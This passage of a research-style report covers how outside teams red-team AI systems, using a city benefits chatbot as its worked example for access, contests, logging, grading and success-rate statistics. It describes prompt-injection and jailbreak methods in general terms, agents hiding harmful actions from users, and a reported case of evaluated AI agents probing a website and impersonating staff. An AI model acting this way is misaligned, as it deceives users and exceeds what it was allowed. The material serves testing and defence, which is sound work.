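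The same developer can share much more in one case than in another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI was more open with gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download. Its engineers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, an experiment that few outsiders have the computing power to repeat. Over several weeks, reviewers examined the records and recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

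The deepest access is to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can also share some of the information they produce, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities can save a lot of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a team that asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). A team that can read the probabilities can estimate the risk almost directly by multiplying those of each word in the answer.

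Testers who can retrain the model on their own examples can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. With full access to the weights, they can also observe and alter the model's internal activity. In experiments on open models, such methods have uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

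The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without spelling out what this means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- Access Level 1 includes the version without safeguards, the chain of thought, control over the filters, basic information about training, and details of how the safeguards work.
- Access Level 2 adds retraining, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests.
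- Access Level 3 adds the model's internal workings and full internal reports.

They think companies could offer Level 2 today. The levels are their own reading of the code, and the European Commission may read it differently. But even Level 1 gives far more access than a text box. A contract that specifies a level and lists what it includes would leave much less room for argument than one that requires "appropriate access".

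Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. A team's notes on how to get past the filters could do serious damage if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on the company's premises, and logs of who opened which file. These measures seem adequate for most testing, though they take up the time of staff who are usually busy with the launch.

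### Time before release

The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most outside evaluations, but developers often give less. Relying on Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Two of the Sonnet 4.5 evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had even less time. Sonnet 4.5 came out after the code was published, but the short test was not necessarily a breach because the code allows exceptions.

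In a week or two, a team can try familiar jailbreaks and run existing benchmarks. It usually can't design a new test for the model, build the software that lets the model attempt a long task, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The team may find only obvious flaws and have little confidence about whether there are others.

If the outsiders have more time, the developer may keep changing the model while they test it, and a flaw they find in the first week may be gone by the fourth. One solution is to let them start on an early version and finish on the one the developer intends to release. OpenAI did this with its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This works only if the team gets the final version early enough to repeat its most important attacks.

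Extra access can partly make up for a short schedule. Seeing the model's word probabilities lets a team reach a reliable estimate with fewer attempts, and a good briefing saves it from having to work out the system's design. Extra paperwork is less useful, since a team with five days will not read 2,000 pages of internal reports. If the launch date is fixed, the commissioner should first ask for whatever saves the testers time.

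### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on the employees who deal with them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate the work. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

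OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) but gave no specifics, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

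The researchers reject this, but they did not all hear the same reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.
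- Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

In the letter, the three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They fear the company may use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

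The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI's account is plausible because a liaison handles confidential material and could mishandle it, but the company has not revealed what information was involved or who received it. Even if OpenAI was justified, employees at other companies may now tell outside evaluators less because they don't know what they are allowed to share. Developers and evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing what the liaison may share. The agreement should also name a second contact and require the developer to tell the evaluator promptly if it removes either person.

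### Legal risks for testers

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation take bigger risks. The terms of service of most leading AI products prohibited jailbreaks when Longpre and colleagues examined them in early 2024. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem was repeatedly suspended without warning and soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

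The evidence comes partly from informal conversations among researchers who chose to do this work, so it does not measure how common such reprisals are. It also leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely, and companies have probably changed some of their terms since then. Still, the description of how researchers adapt is convincing. Many work on models they can download, where they have no account to lose, and some choose mild attacks over the ones most likely to reveal serious harm.

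Outside testers could also be sued under two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who only types a cleverly worded prompt. But OpenAI has accused the New York Times of hacking its model to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit, so the risk of legal action is real. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias might not qualify.

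A contract removes most of these risks for an invited team, and NIST advises developers to waive their terms for testers. But a company can waive only its own rights. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, the bank's permission does not bind the model's developer, so testers need consent from both.

In many countries it is illegal to create sexual images of children, even for a test, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed an offence, even if a contract permits the test. This makes one of the worst harms of image generators among the hardest to check. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests under safeguards. The amendment still needed Parliament's approval at that point. Nobody should begin such a test in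 Britain without legal confirmation that the scheme is in operation and that their authorisation covers the work.

### The safe-harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects people from legal liability or account suspension if they meet set conditions. Some AI companies already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two broader commitments.

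Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

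Researchers, in turn, would have to test only the permitted systems, avoid harming users, stop if they came across private data, and report flaws promptly. They would then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the flaws.

Developers' main difficulty is telling a researcher from a criminal. Both may send the same 50 requests for help with a nerve agent, and a company that ignores them because the user might be a researcher could be making a terrible mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts, much as the University of Michigan did for research on Meta's social media data. Or companies could keep control of access and run an open appeals process for suspended accounts.

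Advance approval seems clearly better for the most dangerous subjects, because an appeal happens only after the model has answered. For bias or false statements, where one more bad output does little harm, appeals may be enough and would exclude fewer people. Companies could still partner only with friendly universities, a risk noted in the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbor's scope unclear.

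Even the full proposal would protect researchers only from civil claims by the companies that adopt it. Only governments could protect them from criminal charges, by statute or through a prosecution policy like the Justice Department's.

### Who does the work, and what it costs them

Developers tend to invite people who resemble their own staff. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes.

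Such a team can easily miss an insult that only speakers of a particular dialect would recognise, or bad advice that only a wheelchair user would spot. Early social media companies also relied on their own employees to judge harmful content, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Inviting people from the affected groups partly addresses this problem, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it can become exploitative if a company asks people to relive their mistreatment without pay. Some outside experts receive only credits, contacts or prestige. Developers also pass work to crowdworkers and overseas contractors, who have less job security and fewer protections than employees.

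Red-teaming can be distressing. To test a chatbot's safeguards against child abuse, a red-teamer may have to study how offenders talk, pretend to be one, and then judge how useful the chatbot's replies would be. Social media moderators who look at disturbing material all day have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also have to invent the abuse themselves, which can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Gillespie and colleagues admit that there is little research on red-teamers specifically, so the size of the problem is unknown, but the work seems similar enough to moderation to justify precautions.

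The usual precautions include content warnings, breaks, and the right to refuse a subject. Companies may also offer counselling, but workers often avoid it if they fear for their jobs or expect their employer to find out. At one public red-teaming event, nobody used the therapists on call. The organisers took this as a good sign, but people may have needed help and not asked for it. Support from colleagues who do the same work can be among the most effective remedies. A strict non-disclosure agreement hinders this because testers may believe they cannot talk to anyone about their day.

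A commissioner can deal with much of this in the contract. It can require fair pay for everyone who tests, including members of the public, and let testers drop a subject without losing money. It can also pay for counselling from a provider that does not report to the employer. The contract should state that confidentiality does not prevent testers from discussing their working conditions or seeking help. Handing the work to an AI system reduces people's exposure, but someone still has to read the worst outputs to check whether the attacks succeeded, and that person needs the same protection.

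## Running an exercise from threat profile to graded result

Once a team has access, it must turn a general concern into results that other people can check. It first describes who could be harmed and how, sets a goal, chooses what to attack and fixes a budget. It then makes the attempts, logs them and grades them. NIST advises setting the goal in advance, and the team should also settle the description of harm, the target and the budget before it sees any results.

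Suppose a city is about to launch a chatbot that advises residents on benefits. The chatbot runs on an outside company's model, searches the city's documents, and can open the case file of a claimant who has logged in. The city worries that one claimant might obtain another's data, and that the chatbot might misstate who qualifies.

### The threat profile

The city starts with threat profiles in NIST's form. For the data leak, it might describe a man whose former partner has moved away to escape him. He has his own account, no technical training and several weeks to spare. He questions the chatbot until it reveals something from her file, then goes to her new address. The team can already see from this profile that the address is the most dangerous item in the file and that one afternoon of testing would be too short.

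The chatbot can misstate the rules without anyone attacking it. A mother asks in plain words whether she can get help with childcare, the chatbot quotes an income limit that is too low, and she never applies. NIST designed its profiles for deliberate misuse, so here the city has to replace the attacker with an ordinary user. Otherwise the team may pressure the chatbot into false answers that no claimant would have prompted, and count each one as a success.

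Case workers can help write profiles because they know which claimants are in danger and which rules people misunderstand. A ready-made list of risks is quicker and may include a harm that nobody at the city has thought of, but it tends to produce entries such as "malicious actor extracts sensitive data". A profile needs another draft if it would fit any chatbot or doesn't make clear how much time and skill the testers need.

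The profile should also state what the attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a public contest. The attacker controls one piece of outside material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. The attacker sees the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to trigger, but gets only one turn. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Without the profile, a reader could easily mistake those rates for a forecast.

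### A goal anyone could recognise

For the data leak, the city sets testers the goal of logging in as one claimant and obtaining another's address, date of birth, payment amount or reason for claiming. It fills a test copy of the system with 200 invented claimants whose details appear nowhere else. If the chatbot gives an address, a grader can check it against these records. An address that matches no record was made up by the chatbot, which is a fault but not a leak. Using invented records also keeps real claimants' data from the testers.

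Testing for false rules takes more preparation. The benefits office lists 40 rules, each with the answer that is correct on the day of the test. An attempt succeeds if a claimant who relied on the chatbot's answer would wrongly apply, wrongly decide not to apply, or expect the wrong amount. The office decides borderline cases in advance. For example, an answer that only refers the claimant to an adviser does not count as false, but an answer that states the rule correctly and omits an exception does if the exception covers the person in the question.

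Testers can instead work from an open brief and look for anything that seems wrong. This suits a new product whose weaknesses nobody knows, but the findings are hard to count or compare. With a fixed goal, signs of trouble include arguments after the test about whether an attempt counted, and attempts that met the goal but would have harmed nobody.

### DEF CON's fixed challenges

The best-known exercise with fixed goals is the DEF CON contest of August 2023. According to the organisers' Business Wire statement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested eight language models on a platform built by Scale AI. Friedler and colleagues, some of whom attended, report that participants got 50-minute slots and that some came back several times.

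Participants chose among 21 challenges, which included extracting a hidden credit card number, making the model assert that some group of people was less valuable than others, and making it claim a qualification such as a therapist's licence. Judges accepted about half of all submissions. The credit card challenge was especially popular, with more than 2,000 submissions, and participants got the number in more than 1,000 of them.

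The organisers later published a transparency report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes its count of over 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. People from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google wrote the report and described their analysis as independent, but Cohere and Google had models in the contest, and the event's partners saw the report before it was published.

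Friedler and colleagues report more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, or at least 21,000 in total, while the organisers report "over 17,000" conversations. People may have submitted one conversation for several challenges, or the organisers may have removed some entries. The "about half" figure is a share of the conversations that people chose to submit, not of everything they tried.

Some participants objected that this was not red-teaming, because challenges fixed in advance cannot reveal failures that nobody has imagined. The objection is fair, but the fixed list also made it possible to count successes and give eight models the same tasks. A follow-up contest at DEF CON took the opposite approach. Its organisers wanted major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, an account by the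 winner of the contest's prize for best single submission.

The city could also set aside two days for testers to explore without a goal, and report what they find separately from the 1,000 attempts at each fixed goal. Any serious unexpected problem would then become a fixed goal in the next round.

### What to test

The team can test any of NIST's three targets: the bare model, the model with its safeguards, or the whole product. One test of the bare model can serve many customers, and a test with the safeguards on can check the vendor's claims about them. But the city would learn little from either about its own two worries, because the model by itself contains no case files to leak and would answer questions about benefits from its training instead of from the city's documents.

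So the city needs to test the whole product, but a failure does not show which part is at fault. If the chatbot gives out an address, the deeper problem may be that the database returns files without checking who is logged in. Someone on the team therefore needs access to the system's internal records.

In a similar exercise run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested generative AI applications for data leaks, according to the agency's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). IMDA observed that simple prompts could be enough to extract data and that applications might behave inconsistently across languages. These observations are preliminary and come without success rates, but they are reason enough for the city to test in every language that many of its claimants speak.

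Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers attack the model. At the macro level, people from several departments question the whole project at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for instance, they decide what the system must never do. At the design stage, they ask how its parts might interact unexpectedly and whether users might come to rely on it too much.

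In the city's case, a reviewer would ask whether the chatbot needs to open case files. If nine in ten residents only want general advice, the city could remove the connection, and the man in the threat profile could no longer reach the files through the chatbot. Testers could attack the chatbot many times without arriving at this suggestion. But a macro review produces arguments, which a manager with a launch date can dismiss more easily than a transcript with somebody's address in it. The city should hold the review first, while the design is still easy to change, and then have testers attack whatever it decides to build.

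A test of the whole product has gone wrong if the testers attacked something other than what the public will use. This happens when the vendor updates the model during the test, or when the test copy has a filter that the live version lacks.

### A month of attacks on AI agents

When testing the real product would be too dangerous or is not yet possible, a team can build a replica. The security company Gray Swan did this in a competition that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated workplaces, each with its own tools, rules and forbidden outcome, in which 22 models acted as the agent. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios every week. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded,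 and every model failed repeatedly.

One scenario closely resembles the benefits chatbot. An agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients and was instructed never to look up anyone except the current user. Contestants had to obtain another patient's information. Across all scenarios about confidential data, attackers succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly and in 29.8% when they hid the attack in outside material that the agent read.

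The city should therefore check whether its chatbot reads anything that strangers can write, such as letters that claimants upload. The chatbot may still do better than the clerk, whose rule against looking up other patients was in its written instructions. A model can fail to follow an instruction, but a database that checks the login will block access to the file whatever the model requests. Replicas can easily omit such protections or include ones that the real product lacks.

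Gray Swan has since repeated the format. One successor, described by Dziemian and colleagues, had 464 participants and 13 models, and CAISI used the data in its research on agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. In October the company announced a contest with $300,000 in prizes for attacks hidden in material that agents read (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Models on its public platform have their safeguards on, but in private contests, vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards.

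### The budget and the stopping rule

The city gives each goal 1,000 attempts. Four people who each make 25 careful attempts a day would need ten working days for one goal, while a program could make them all in an afternoon. A fixed number of attempts makes the success rate easy to calculate. A fixed period is closer to what an attacker faces, but it makes a team with fast typists or better software look more successful than it is. Stopping at the first success takes fewer attempts and makes sense if a single leak would be enough to delay the launch, but it gives a poor estimate of how often leaks happen.

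Another option is to stop when the team no longer finds anything new. This is appealing when the aim is to discover flaws, but the team may never reach that point. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks against every model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes a program for attacking AI agents, reports that the range of attacks the program found was still growing as it generated more.

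Attempts are getting cheaper. After 1,500 attacks, AutoRedClaw's average cost per successful attack was at most 10 cents. The prize money in the 2025 competition works out to about $2.77 per success. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different targets and neither includes the cost of staff to set up the test. They suggest that attempts will soon cost less than paying people to check the results, and the city's budget should reflect that.

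A gap between the plan and the report is a sign that something went wrong. If the plan specified 1,000 attempts and the report covers 873, the report should include the reason testing stopped early.

### People, programs or both

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods, and the company uses all three. People can judge whether an odd answer matters, and they bring experience that a program may lack. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

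Programs have overtaken people on some tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-Red* (2026), about a model it had trained to attack other models because existing methods could not keep up with demand. The model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Appen, a company with a commercial interest in AI testing, warns that the comparison covers one kind of attack in one set of prepared scenarios. The caution is fair, but the gap is too large to ignore. An earlier comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), found that programs did better on most challenges, especially those that reward systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that called for a new idea.

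All such comparisons are shaky. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant makes human attackers look weaker than they are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 testers, of whom only 1,179 broke any model, in figures that appear to come from a November 2026 contest. A program's attempts also cost far less than a person's, so comparing success rates per attempt can mislead. A buyer would learn more from the number of different flaws each method finds for the same money.

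An attack program's main weakness is repetition. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. One broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one version of the model to resist each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and on only 11 against the version trained on the smaller one.

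The researchers think that both programs kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection was no more varied. The test used only forty tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A team that reports hundreds of successes has found only one flaw if they are all the same trick in different words.

For the benefits chatbot, a mixture of human and automated testing seems best. The city has people write 200 attempts at each goal and a program generate 800 variations on them. For the data leak, the human testers play the former partner. For the false rules, case workers write questions in the words claimants use, and the program varies the family, income and language. This keeps the questions realistic and covers more combinations than people would write by hand.

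Automated attackers also need to be contained. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Gray Swan attacks its own test environments before using them, monitors the agents, and requires a human participant to be in charge of each one. The city should cut its test copy off from real case files, outgoing email and the open internet. Any traffic to an outside address means the test copy is not fully isolated.

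### The log

Each log entry must record the full conversation, the time, the goal, the person or program that made the attempt, and the exact version and settings of the product. It should also show whether the attempt was a variation on an earlier one. If the system can take actions, the log must include them too, because the visible answer may conceal them. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its reply to the user.

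In 14 of the city's 1,000 attempts at the data leak, the chatbot requested another claimant's file and the database denied the request. None of the 14 counts as a success, since the tester learned nothing. But the engineers now know that the database's checks prevented these leaks and that they must not loosen them.

A team may be tempted to keep only the successes, because failed attempts fill a lot of storage and seem useless. Without them, though, nobody can calculate a rate. The team also has to define an attempt, and the large public exercises have all done so differently:

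| Exercise | Testers | Models | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 8 | About half of submissions | About 50% of submissions |
| Agent competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | Over 62,000 | 3.4% of attempts, or 12.7% of sessions |
| Successor described by Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 13 | 8,648 | 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions |
| Gray Swan contest, apparently November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 157,308 | 2.8% of messages |

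Dziemian and colleagues show how the same contest can produce two such different rates. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and ask for a verdict only if the reply looked promising. Removing exact duplicates left 271,588 attempts but only 67,634 submissions. A developer would prefer to quote the 3.2% success rate per attempt and a critic the 12.8% per submission, and both figures would be correct. The city avoids this problem by counting every conversation as one attempt, whether or not the tester thought it had worked.

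Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the team should repeat each successful attack several times and log how often it works again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that never works again still counts as a success, but if most never do, the team may have logged the wrong model version or settings.

Complete logs are also dangerous because they contain working attacks. After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all of which worked on one openly available model and on no closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and shared the full data with the British and American government institutes. The city should decide before the test who may read the logs and when to delete them.

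### The grades

A simple program can grade a goal if success leaves an exact trace, such as a planted address or a forbidden action. The program is fast and consistent, but it will miss an address that the chatbot spells out in words or translates. Another AI model can grade looser goals cheaply, though it also makes mistakes. People are slow and expensive, and NIST's pilot showed that they can't always decide whether a goal was met.

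Dziemian and colleagues used a program in 32 of their 41 scenarios to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. An AI grader then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it had kept the attack hidden. An attack passed only if it scored above 7 on every criterion. The researchers based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data.

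The 2025 competition used AI graders first and let contestants appeal to human experts. This saves a lot of work, but it probably overcounts successes, because contestants have good reason to appeal rejections but none to appeal successes that the AI graders awarded by mistake. A random check of accepted attempts would correct for this.

AI graders are least reliable when judging an output requires specialist knowledge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on AI graders and automatic detectors, and lists this as a limitation because, for some of its goals, only an expert could tell whether an output was harmful. Benefit rules pose a similar problem, since a grader that does not know the income limit changed in April will pass an answer that uses last year's figure.

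For the data leak, the city has a program compare every answer with the 200 invented records, and a person reads any close match. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. For the false rules, two benefits officers grade each answer separately, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote the question, and a third settles their disagreements. They find 80 false answers in 1,000, of which 46 give the same outdated income limit for childcare support. Anyone with the log and the grading rules can now check how the city arrived at these rates of 0% and 8%, though what they show about the chatbot in real use is a separate question.

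If the two officers often disagreed, that would mean the definition of a false answer was too vague. The city would then have to rewrite it and grade all 1,000 answers again, including those on which the officers had agreed. An AI grader needs a similar check. If lowering its threshold from 7 to 6 would double the number of successes, somebody should read the answers that count as successes only at the lower threshold before the city publishes a rate.

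## Reading success rates and failed attacks

In the city's test of its benefits chatbot, testers got 80 false answers to 1,000 questions and found no data leak in 1,000 attempts. One confirmed false answer is enough to prove that the chatbot can misinform people, and the other 79 only help to estimate how often it does. The failed attempts don't prove that the chatbot can't leak data, because the testers may have missed a leak.

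CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew the same distinction after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so CSET describes its results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The outcome may change when the developer updates the model or its guardrails, or when different people do the testing. CSET also warns that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety to mean that the model will be safe afterwards. The warning is sound, but with a few assumptions, a null result still sets an upper limit on how common a flaw can be.

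### What zero in 1,000 rules out

If each attempt has the same chance p of causing a leak, independent of the others, then the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 0.004%, so the city can dismiss a leak rate that high. If p were 0.1%, it would be 37%, so the city can't dismiss that rate. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the leak rate that would give all failures only 5% of the time, which here is about 0.3%. They call this the 95% upper bound, and when every attempt fails, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

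If all 1,000 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often people attack the chatbot. With 50,000 hostile attempts a year, a 0.3% rate would mean about 150 disclosures. This is roughly the worst case consistent with the test, and the true number may be zero. If a report gives only "0%", readers can't tell whether the testers made 1,000 attempts or 50, and with 50 the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

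The team would need about 150,000 attempts without a leak to bring the worst case down to one disclosure a year. The log already contains evidence that is easier to obtain: the database denied 14 requests for other claimants' files. At that rate, 50,000 hostile attempts a year would lead to about 700 such requests, and only the database check would prevent a disclosure. Engineers can inspect that check directly, and if it is sound, it supports the null result much better than another 10,000 prompts would.

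### When 1,000 attempts count as 50

The city's attempts were not really independent, because a program generated 800 of them by varying the other 200. If the chatbot resists a trick, it will probably resist the same trick reworded. The human testers also worked together and probably shared ideas.

Suppose the whole exercise drew on only 50 ideas, each of which accounts for 20 attempts. Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If n attempts fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of attempts is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The effect on the city's bound is large:

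| Likeness within a group (ρ) | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound | Worst case in 50,000 hostile attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 disclosures |
| 0.5 | About 95 | About 3% | About 1,600 disclosures |
| 1 | 50 | 6% | 3,000 disclosures |

Because every attempt failed, the team cannot estimate ρ from the outcomes and has to judge it from how similar the prompts are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, shows one way to measure similarity. The researchers built attacks from a set of 67 known techniques. They measured the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques both use by the number that at least one uses. They used this measure to discount near-duplicates among successful attacks, but a team could compare failed attacks in the same way.

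Corrections of this kind don't extend the bound to attacks that nobody tried. If no tester uploaded a letter with hidden instructions for the chatbot, the city has made zero attempts of that type, and it can't calculate a bound because that would require dividing 3 by zero.

Success rates can depend heavily on which attacks are chosen. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their techniques on four leading models, along with 500 combinations of the same techniques chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations qualified (6.3%), compared with 385 of the expert's (77%).

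Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if one exists, an attacker who followed their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it, whereas finding one for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. They give the same $14,200 for both strong models in all five fields, and for the two weaker models in biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any safeguard. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that it is "not a certificate of safety".

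### One try or ten

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers who break a system in 5% of single tries will therefore break it in about 40% of ten-try sessions. A system that they break in 20% of ten-try sessions has a single-try rate of about 2.2%. A buyer who saw only "5%" and "20%" would probably choose the first system, although the second is harder to break.

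| Single-try rate | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.2% | 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

The 0.3% row matters to the city because the city's threat profile describes a man with several weeks to spare. If the leak rate were at that upper bound and he tried 100 times, he would have about a one in four chance of getting information from his former partner's file.

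These conversions assume that every request is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Two chatbots can both fail in 20% of single tries but have very different ten-try rates. If one always fails on the same fifth of requests and never on the rest, its ten-try rate is still 20%. If the other has a 20% chance of failing each time, whatever the request, its ten-try rate is 89%. When success rates vary by request, the formula gives only the highest ten-try rate that fits a given single-try average. A 5% average could therefore mean anything from 5% to 40% over ten tries, and finding the actual rate requires a log with separate results for each request. An attacker who learns from failed tries could exceed even 40%.

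This is one of the problems that led Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, to ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when attack success rates can be compared. They require that the rates estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, and that they measure those quantities accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, however large the trial was.

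Some published comparisons give one attack method more tries than another. One paper reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method on a version of the model Llama 2, against 31% for an established method. The researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and graded the most promising one, but they generated only one answer with the established method. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the new method's lead may come entirely from the extra tries.

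Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without a jailbreak. They gave a small version of Llama 2 each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of about 50 tries scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that sellers of sophisticated attack tools should first show that their tools work better than asking the same question 50 times.

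### When the grader is wrong

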